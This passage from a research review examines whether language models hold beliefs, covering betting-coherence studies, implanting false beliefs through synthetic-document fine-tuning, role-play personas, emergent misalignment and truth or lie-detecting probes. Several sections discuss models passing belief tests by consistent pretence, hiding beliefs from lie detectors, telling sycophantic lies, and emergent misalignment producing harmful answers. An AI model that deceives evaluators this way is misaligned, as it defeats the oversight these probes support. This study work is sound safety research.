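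Other researchers have found large gaps between the confidence models express and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured each model's confidence on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. In a separate prompt, they showed the model a market probability and told it to bet. The models bet on the side their confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

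The models mostly understood the task. When the question was whether a fair coin would land heads, six of the seven always chose the right side. Their bets on real questions were also stable. The sides they chose under two different instructions about risk had a correlation of about 90%. The models were betting consistently, but not according to the confidence that Pal and colleagues had measured.

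Models may have bet against their earlier estimates because the betting prompt changed their beliefs. The prompt included the market's probability and an instruction to form an estimate before betting. A model might give 0.42 when asked without the market's probability, then revise its estimate to 0.48 after seeing that the market's is 0.45. It would then bet on "yes", against its first estimate but in line with its second. Such revisions could explain many of the cases where the first estimate was close to the market's probability, but they are a less convincing explanation where models bet against predictions they had made with high confidence.

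Pal and colleagues also offered models a search tool that would give reliable answers to trivia questions. Models should search more when they are less confident, but most did so with only moderate consistency, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence had almost no relationship to searching. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Here a score of 1 means that models always defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. GPT-4o scored 0.84, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model, scored only 0.44.

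*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure when wrong answers carry a penalty. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when the penalty was high enough that they should have abstained. In Smolin and Wilder's terms, these models may have had usable degrees of belief but the wrong thresholds.

Yamin and colleagues used a stricter test of whether a stated probability guides decisions. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease only in the first group. If patients in the first group are ill more often than those in the second, the model based its decisions partly on information that its stated probability left out. If a roughly rational agent reports its real belief, its decision should not help predict who is ill once the stated probability is known.

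All four model configurations failed this test on all four medical tasks. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and task clearly violated this condition, but six others were inconclusive.

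### Coherence between events and over time

A model can also act sensibly on each of its degrees of belief even when they contradict one another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured such contradictions by treating a model's stated probabilities as prices and calculating how much a bettor could win from it with certainty. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 to a stock's return falling in each of two neighbouring ranges, but 0.82 to its falling in either, when the sum is 0.78. A bettor can buy the two separate bets, sell the combined one and profit whatever the stock does.

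Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 related events, each in a separate session. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. In further tests, irrelevant remarks, such as one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent. The largest effects were about ten times the original incoherence. Random sampling explains little of this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished. GPT-OSS-120B seems able to make its probabilities coherent when it sees the questions together, but its answers from separate sessions don't form a coherent set.

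Degrees of belief should also follow Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of flu, and estimates that 90% of people with flu have a fever and 30% of similar people without flu do. On learning that the patient has a fever, it should raise its estimate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. If it raises it to 70%, the update is inconsistent with its other estimates. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured such inconsistencies for several methods of getting models to take in evidence. Some methods produced nearly correct updates, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities are inaccurate, so calculating correctly from them can lead to worse results.

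Newer models can do the calculation itself very well. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that models generally violated the rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed the exact probabilities in the simpler cases, and when they could run code, they came close even where no exact formula exists. The tests included invented proteins, whose properties no model could have learned in training. These results show that a model can update correctly when it treats the problem as a calculation, but not that it does so when a user mentions a new symptom in passing.

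### Whether the findings conflict

Most of these findings are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, whose test can't reveal contradictions between events because all 16 questions about a case concern the same event. In the stock example, a model could accept and decline bets on each range exactly as 0.40, 0.38 and 0.82 require. It would do perfectly on Smolin and Wilder's test and still lose money to Andrews and Sarkar's bettor. Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Terra. It was among the more predictable models in Smolin and Wilder's study, but in Andrews and Sarkar's its answers were no more coherent than those of GPT-OSS-120B, which had the lowest guaranteed profit. Yamin and colleagues likewise found that models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities weren't necessarily better at keeping those probabilities consistent with one another.

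The conflict with Pal and colleagues is more direct, since both teams compared stated probabilities with bets. Differences between the models probably explain part of it. Pal and colleagues tested an earlier generation, and Smolin and Wilder also found weak links between belief and action in their less capable models. The prompts differed too, because Smolin and Wilder offered fixed payoffs and never showed a market estimate. Nobody has yet run Pal and colleagues' three experiments on Smolin and Wilder's best-performing models, which would show how much the gap between belief and action has closed.

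### What a sceptic can still deny

Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Ned Block's lookup table would pass their test if its stored answers were consistent, and so would a simple medical risk score that added points for age and blood pressure and compared the total with a threshold. An interpretationist may accept that such a score has a very limited sort of belief, as McCarthy said of the thermostat. On the representational account, the test leaves open whether a model has beliefs because it doesn't examine activations.

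Each of the 16 prompts told the model to reason before it answered, so its answers could agree even if it held no estimate before the question came. A strong model could write that the risk is about 15%, note that the threshold is 10%, and recommend screening. Its answers would then agree because it reached a similar estimate each time. The test also covers only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, usually with the payoffs spelled out. It doesn't show whether a coding agent's belief about a file will still guide its actions an hour into a task.

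The most important gap for safety is that a model could pass the test by pretending consistently. A model with the goal of protecting Jamie could state a low probability that Jamie is a werewolf, vote against eliminating Jamie and decline the bets. The inferred number would then be the degree of belief that the model was pretending to have. A model playing a character who trusts Jamie might give the same 16 answers. Yamin and colleagues likewise note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass their own tests.

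## Implanted beliefs and role-played beliefs

Testers could more easily tell a real belief from a consistent pretence if they knew in advance what the model believed. Some researchers therefore supply the belief themselves. They choose a false claim that is new to the model, get the model to accept it, and measure how closely the model's use of the claim resembles its use of ordinary knowledge. They also compare the altered model with the original. If the original recommends baking cakes at 350°F and the altered model recommends 450°F, the researchers know that their change caused the difference. They still have to find out whether they changed a belief or only what the model says.

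### Belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measure three parts of *belief depth*. *Generality* is how far the model uses an implanted claim in tasks only indirectly related to it. *Robustness* is how well the claim survives further reasoning and hostile questions. *Internal similarity* is how closely the activations for the claim resemble those for true statements. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition doesn't help here because the claim is deliberately false.

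The experiment used 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ended | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad government in December 2024 failed |

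For each claim there was a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. In the cake world, for example, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla. Slocum and colleagues then compared three ways of implanting the claim in Llama 3.3 70B:

- *Prompting.* Claude wrote 20 system prompts, which are instructions that a model reads before the conversation starts. The researchers used the most convincing one.
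- *Weight editing.* A program called AlphaEdit looked for a layer that stored the old association and changed its weights, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" led to 450°F instead of 350°F.
- *Synthetic-document fine-tuning.* A language model wrote 40,000 documents set in the false world, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers trained Llama on these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so Llama read roughly 20 million tokens supporting a single claim.

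### One claim through the tests

To test generality for the cake claim, Slocum and colleagues gave the model a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven. A preset of 450°F would be evidence that the model was using the implanted claim. They also asked a causal question about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning how hot the ovens were. Finally, they asked for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions, of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. This depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. In one of their examples, the fine-tuned model used 450°F in this kind of estimate.

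Across the 24 claims, the prompted and fine-tuned models usually reasoned from the false claim, but they often failed to use egregious claims in practical tasks. Weight editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a claim without changing the rest. One subtle claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked about the curriculum of a finance degree, the prompted and fine-tuned models both recommended psychology courses and cited the invented research behind the claim. The edited model gave general advice and never mentioned it.

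Prompting and fine-tuning didn't differ in generality, which isn't surprising, since a model normally uses the information in its prompt, but they did differ in robustness. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model then correctly answered that the Kansas amendment had been defeated, while the fine-tuned model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

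In the hostile debate, a second model had four turns to expose contradictions in the claim and persuade the first model to abandon it. Against the cake claim, it might point out that a cake would burn on the outside before the middle had set. In a debate about Kansas, it argued that such a narrow vote was unlikely to have brought an abortion ban into force immediately. The fine-tuned model answered each objection with details from the false world. The prompted model eventually conceded that its story was "problematic" but did not fully withdraw the claim. Fine-tuned models generally kept their implanted beliefs through these debates, while prompted models often gave theirs up.

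More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on six of the claims and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. Its position changed during the reasoning at most about 10% of the time. On the cake claim, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice and compared the two temperatures, but its final answer was 450°F.

To check whether the fine-tuned model was only pretending to believe the false claims, the researchers told an unaltered model to pretend that each claim was true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when they told it to examine its reasoning. They also tested situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm, which gives a model trained to be harmless a reason to stop pretending. For subtle claims and claims about events before the training data ended, the pretending model gave up the false claim much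 more often than the fine-tuned one. This is good evidence that fine-tuning did more than teach the model to pretend.

### Where implanted beliefs fail

The fine-tuned model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets orbiting other stars. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. This is much like one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases.

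Claims that were less plausible to the original model were harder to implant. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. That probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures.

The fine-tuned models also often accepted the truth when a simulated web search returned a detailed, apparently authoritative account of it. But for most kinds of claim, the unaltered model moved about as far towards the falsehood when a simulated search returned the false account. Accepting a search result that contradicts an implanted belief is therefore poor evidence that the belief was shallow, because search results weakened ordinary knowledge too.

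Implanted claims also came up in unrelated conversations, where people rarely bring up their own beliefs. In an early version of the training, a model that had learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio was liable to mention the drug in advice on writing a novel. Mixing web pages into the training data and starting each synthetic document with a special tag greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

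The evidence from activations is mixed. Slocum and colleagues used 200 statements about ordinary facts to train a truth probe, which classifies statements as true or false from a model's activations. In models prompted with false claims or fine-tuned on them, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most blatantly false claims. It therefore did not distinguish the prompted models, which dropped their claims under pressure, from the fine-tuned ones, which kept them. The probe may have been partly detecting what was true according to the text in the model's context.

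For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 untouched topics. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the claims implanted by fine-tuning about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers found no single direction in the activations that separated these missed claims from real knowledge.

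However, a claim could be detectable even if the model believed it. When Slocum and colleagues broke the stricter probe down into features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model was treating the claims as suppositions. Others responded to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting the documents' style.

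### Playing a historical character

Slocum and colleagues also put a notice on every synthetic document stating that the document was false. The notice weakened only the egregious beliefs. But they also trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the model didn't believe the claim. It seems that a model can learn to act on a claim as part of a role without otherwise accepting it.

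Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were general types, such as a chronicler from ancient Athens. For each persona, they collected two sets of 120 false statements on similar topics. The person would probably have accepted the *era-believed* statements but would have rejected the *era-false* ones. One era-believed statement for Darwin was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Because both sets are false, a difference in how the model treats them can't come simply from how it treats falsehoods in general.

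The researchers induced the personas in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in four ways. The first was a system prompt describing the character. The second was a prompt with up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without the person's name. The third was *persona fine-tuning*, which trained the model on 300 answers written in character. The fourth was *character training*, in which another model wrote replies based on a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The researchers trained the original model to prefer these replies to its own out-of-character ones, then trained it on descriptions of itself written in character.

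For comparison, they included *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues had discovered. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. After such training, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, compared with none before.

Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes with a scale on which 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. To test commitment, they presented a false claim as the model's own statement and followed it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. The table gives the results for Llama.

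| Method | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Defended when challenged | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 or 0.20, depending on the layer | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Each probe figure for character training is the shift for era-believed statements minus the shift for era-false ones. The figure for emergent misalignment covers false claims that deny historical atrocities or praise their perpetrators, and comes from the layer where character training scored 0.20.

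The two prompting methods had little effect on the probe's readings, and models defended era-believed claims less often after prompting than after persona fine-tuning. Failed role-play doesn't explain this, because Llama identified itself as the character every time with the descriptive system prompt, compared with 98% of the time after persona fine-tuning. When a fine-tuned model withdrew a claim, it often stayed in character, as if Darwin had changed his mind about the aether. The fine-tuned models didn't give way to every challenge, since they defended claims that were both true and accepted in the character's era in 65% of cases.

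Sturgeon and colleagues' finding about prompts seems to conflict with that of Slocum and colleagues, whose ordinary probe often classified prompted falsehoods as true. Differences between the prompts may explain this. Slocum and colleagues used a system prompt containing arguments for the claim they later probed. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts described Darwin without listing his false beliefs, so the model had to infer them.

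### Similar behaviour with a smaller probe shift

Character training made Llama defend its claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but changed the probe's output less. This is probably partly because character training directly rewards in-character replies. Saying "You're right, there is no aether" is out of character for Darwin, so the model can learn to defend the claim without treating the aether as real. The training on bad medical advice didn't teach the model how to reply about history, so the later change in how it represented historical atrocities must have come from some wider effect.

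Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. As evidence, they point out that misalignment training rotated the direction in the activations that separates true from false. At one layer of Llama, the directions before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.82 for persona fine-tuning. But character training rotated the direction even more, with a similarity of 0.40, so the amount of rotation can't explain why emergent misalignment shifted the probe's readings more.

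Character training seems to have changed more than the model's manner of speaking. The trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The size of the probe shift depends heavily on how it is measured. At one layer, the shift was 0.20 with a probe retrained on the altered model, 0.04 with the original model's probe and scale, and 0.39 with the original probe's direction but a scale reset for the altered model. Emergent misalignment produced a larger shift than character training both with retrained probes and with the original probe and scale.

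The behavioural scores aren't strictly comparable either. The emergent misalignment scores cover 13 categories of false statement, including ordinary errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The misaligned model defended falsehoods at high rates in all 13, even though its probe readings for ordinary errors hardly moved. Its defence of a particular claim is therefore weak evidence that it believed the claim. Probe and behavioural scores agreed better for persona fine-tuning. Models defended about 7% of statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below the mean, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above it.

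The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between emergent misalignment and simple role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, to match the amount of bad medical advice used to train the misaligned model. The Lovelace model defended 3% of its false claims, while the misaligned model defended 46%. The probe shifts were 0.17 for the Lovelace model and 0.44 for the misaligned model.

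### Emergent misalignment as a change of belief

A probe shift of 0.28 is only about a quarter of the distance between an average falsehood and an average truth, so it would be an exaggeration to say the misaligned model believes that the Holocaust never happened. Still, the same pattern appeared in all three models that Sturgeon and colleagues tested, and also when they trained a model on insecure code instead of medical advice.

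Other researchers interpret emergent misalignment differently. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a model acquiring a character's dispositions, rather than losing competence or having its knowledge corrupted. The probe results fit this view fairly well, because a villainous character might excuse an atrocity and still know ordinary facts, such as where Paris is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) instead suggests that the phenomenon partly reflects superficial features of the training data. It reports that training could switch models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour, with no consistent internal sign of the change.

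*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) suggests that misalignment can result from a failure to change a belief. Its experiments trained models on false facts until every model asserted them. The more strongly a truth probe still favoured the original fact, the more misaligned the model became. Asserting something the model doesn't believe may therefore contribute to misalignment, although this evidence is only a correlation. This result doesn't contradict Sturgeon and colleagues, because a model could still represent the original fact as true while its representation of other subjects changed.

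### How much the method can establish

Experiments with implanted beliefs are much easier to interpret than tests of beliefs the model already had, because the researchers know when the claim was introduced, what supported it and how the model behaved without it. They can also implant true claims in the same way, as Slocum and colleagues did, to separate the effects of falsehood from those of the training.

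But Smith and colleagues point out that this doesn't reveal whether the implanting worked. To find out, a tester has to use the same methods as for any other belief, and role-play and changes of context can distort the results in the same ways. If a model says 450°F in one conversation and 350°F in another, the tester can't tell which answer is its real belief just from knowing that it was trained on 40,000 documents about hot ovens.

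The results also depend on how well the truth probes work. Researchers usually train them on plain facts, such as which category a company or a plant belongs to, and then assume that they measure belief in very different claims. *What happens when you train models on false facts* found that training on false facts made true and false statements harder to separate with a simple probe. A lower reading after such training could therefore mean that the probe had become less reliable, even if the belief hadn't changed.

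Both studies also used language models to judge the answers, and the instructions to the judges affected the scores. In Slocum and colleagues' causal test, the judges counted an answer as belief in the truth if it was consistent with the truth and mentioned nothing specific to the false claim. In the Fermi test, the judges counted an answer that mentioned neither version as ambiguous, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers. An answer that discussed bakeries without giving a temperature could therefore lower the rate of implanted belief in the causal test but have no effect on it in the Fermi test.

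Finally, implanted beliefs may differ from those a model acquires in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues took a model that had already been trained as an assistant and trained it on thousands of documents that agreed about one claim. In pretraining, a model sees most facts in scattered passages by authors who may disagree, while it is learning everything else. Slocum and colleagues also found that training on varied documents made the model use an implanted claim more widely in its reasoning than training on paraphrases of one description, although both worked about equally well on direct questions. How a model learned a claim can therefore affect how deeply it believes it. A model that passes tests of belief after training on 20 million tokens about cakes might not pass the same tests for a fact it saw a few times in pretraining.

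## Reading truth values and future words from activations

The studies of implanted and role-played beliefs relied on truth probes. These probes are attractive because they don't depend on the model's output, which may be a lie or part of a role. Researchers have looked for plans similarly, by training probes to predict words that a model hasn't written yet. A successful probe isn't enough to show that the model has a belief or a plan.

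### Probes trained on labelled statements

A model can write a false sentence because it chooses one word at a time. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) give the example of a model that has written "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of". The town is in Morocco, which isn't a republic, so the model can no longer finish the sentence correctly and writes "Niger". Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that a model should still detect such mistakes, because true and false statements tend to have different continuations. For instance, a writer who states that the sun orbits the Earth may well add that this is an old misconception.

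They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", and recorded the activations of two models with about 7 billion weights each. They then trained a small neural network to label the statements as true or false from the activations. They tested the network only on topics left out of its training, and it was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. When they showed one of the models a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether other statements were true, the model did little better than guessing.

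In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues give a possible reason why such a signal exists. They trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. Telling the two apart therefore helped the model predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts, and only much later learned to separate true from false along a direction in its activations.

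Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used an even simpler probe on Meta's Llama 2 models. They averaged the activations for true statements (μ⁺) and for false ones (μ⁻), and used the difference, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, as a candidate truth direction. The probe takes the dot product of a new activation with θ and converts the result into a probability. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

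These probes might detect likely text instead of true text. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negated sentences, whose likely completions are often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes that they trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true from false sentences in some datasets of this kind, so the truth probes must have detected more than likelihood.

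They also added θ to the activations for false statements and asked the model whether the statements were true. On their scale, 0 means that adding θ had no effect and 1 means that the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did true statements. For Llama 2 13B, a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. Logistic regression, a more common way to train a linear probe, found a direction in the same data that scored only 0.33. The two probes classified the statements about equally well, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses what the probe detects.

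### Finding truth without labels

People can label only statements whose truth they know, but they would most like to read a model's beliefs about everything else. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that treats a statement and its negation as opposites. It trains a probe to give a probability p⁺ to the statement and p⁻ to the negation, and to make this loss as small as possible on average:

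L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term, the confidence loss, prevents a probe from scoring perfectly by always outputting 0.5. The table gives the loss for "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals" under five possible probes.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
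| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe that labels "cats are mammals" as true can have the same loss as one that labels it as false, because the loss doesn't depend on the correct answer. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading of the probe's output gave the higher accuracy, so a useless probe would still score 50%. A probe that outputs 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation is coherent, but it has a higher loss than one with more extreme outputs. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1, so they can't serve as degrees of belief.

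The most obvious difference between the two sentences is the word "not", or in most of Burns and colleagues' data, whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". To keep the probe from using this difference, they subtracted each group's average activation from its members. Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was then right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When misleading prompts began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. The probe seemed able to find correct answers that the model represented internally but did not output.

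### Why the early probes failed

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), who later proposed the four conditions on belief representations, rebuilt both kinds of probe on a larger Llama model in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. It classified only 37% to 41% of negated statements correctly, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. When they added the affirmative versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60%.

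CCS did no better on their simple sentences, with an accuracy of 50% to 57%. At one layer, it gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, whether or not they were true. This makes the loss almost zero, but the probe was detecting the word "not", despite the step that was supposed to hide it.

A better way of hiding the word might fix that fault, but Levinstein and Herrmann also make the more general objection that a probe can be perfectly consistent without isolating truth. For example, a probe might detect whether a claim is both true and commonly believed. The probability that a claim is both and the probability that it is not both must add up to 1. Probes trained on labels can't isolate truth either, for the same reason that accuracy alone doesn't establish belief.

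Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove a stronger result in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe that depends only on that property can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss. The probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 otherwise. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question.

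The proof doesn't show that training would ever find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but its accuracy fell to 50%, and in many training runs it identified the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt reported that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. This prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so a model might reasonably have adopted her opinion, but the random-word result is harder to explain this way. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods of this kind to have the same trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character in the text believes.

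### How newer probes generalise

Negation turned out to be the easier problem. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements at every layer of a model. From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified new affirmative statements almost perfectly. Up to layer 10, they classified nearly all true negated statements as false and false ones as true, but probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated statements. The early-layer errors can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used the last layers.

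*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that whether a probe fails on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. Marks and Tegmark's comparison of two model sizes fits this. In Llama 2 13B, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was the reverse of the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70B model both kinds of statement shared a direction.

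*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined this case with a control classifier that uses only the wording of the statements, not the activations. After training on "larger than" statements, the control got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned that a big number followed by a small one means "true". Marks and Tegmark's probe scored 7% on the 13B model, hardly better than the control, and 55% on the 70B model. Although 55% is close to chance, it is far above the control's score of zero, which suggests that the larger model's activations held something more than wording. On most of the datasets, the control did little better than chance when tested on statements of the same kind as its training data, so wording doesn't explain the probes' success there.

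Probes have had more trouble with lies than with plain statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B and found that those trained on one of five types of truth worked well on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every type at once worked for all of them, so this model does have a general truth direction, but finding it required labelled examples of each type of lie. Probes transferred better to sycophantic lies in base models than in chat models, which suggests that training a model as an assistant changes how it represents this kind of falsehood.

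Role-play causes similar failures. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses they collected from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Some of these probes may have been responding to the role-play prompt more than to the falsehoods.

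Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide a belief, and checked the models' chains of thought to confirm that they held it. Every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the chain of thought still did well, but partly because Cooney had used the same text to establish what the models believed. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

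### Predicting words that the model hasn't written

Hanna and Ameisen describe three attempts to decode a model's future output, each looking further ahead than the last. Koyena Pal and colleagues (2023) decoded the tokens that a model would write soon after the current one, though they didn't call this planning. Pochinkov (2025) tried to decode the topic of a paragraph from activations taken just before the model started writing it, using Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a different prompt and has a model generate a description of its content. Dong and colleagues (2025) asked models to write stories and trained probes on the prompt's activations to predict features of the whole response, such as which animal would appear. They treated successful prediction as evidence of planning.

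How far ahead a probe can predict words depends on the text. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on the continuations that three large models wrote for ordinary passages. Accuracy fell with every extra token of distance, and eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a list of the most common tokens. The probes did far better on rhyming couplets, where the rhyme also came about eight tokens after the line break on average. The models therefore seem to carry information about distant words mainly when the task requires it, although a simple probe trained on 1,000 passages could easily miss some of that information.

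When a probe can predict a later word, the model may have computed that word for later use or because the present word depends on it. Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish between these two cases. In the earlier example about the capital of Texas, computing "Austin" early would be preparation for later. In the example about financial records, the immediate choice of "an" depends on "accountant".

This distinction nearly reverses Hanna and Ameisen's classification, which counts the accountant case as planning and excludes the Austin case. Either choice is defensible, since preparing for the future and working back from a goal are both part of what people mean by planning. Probing can't settle the choice, because a probe could decode the later word in both sentences.

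### Whether a predictable animal is a planned one

Hanna and Ameisen repeated Dong and colleagues' experiment to test whether successful decoding is evidence of planning. They took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked several models to continue each story with one sentence that introduced a new animal. For each model, they kept only the stories continued with one of the four animals it produced most often, which usually left 600 or more. They then trained a small neural network to predict the animal from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

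For Llama 3 8B, the model Dong and colleagues used, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This closely matched the original result. Two of the Qwen3 models came near 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. While the model continued the first prompt, they replaced its last-token activations in every layer at once with those from the second. If the information the probe had found there determined the animal, the model should have written the second prompt's animal. It did so less than 10% of the time in every model, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

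The result doesn't rule out planning. The first sentence of the original story was still in the context, so the model could attend to it again when it wrote the animal. A plan stored at several positions would also survive a change to one of them, and Hanna and Ameisen accept that an intervention might have to change several features at once. Their other argument doesn't depend on where the information was stored. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". The words before "fox" would suit a cat or a squirrel equally well, so even if the model had chosen the fox in advance, it hadn't used that choice to prepare the sentence.

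The probe may have been predicting the animal from the setting. If a story begins beside a pond, a reader could guess that a duck or a frog will appear, even if the author has not yet chosen one. A classifier given only the first sentence, like the wording control for truth probes, would show how much of the probe's score came from such clues.

### Three objections to decoding

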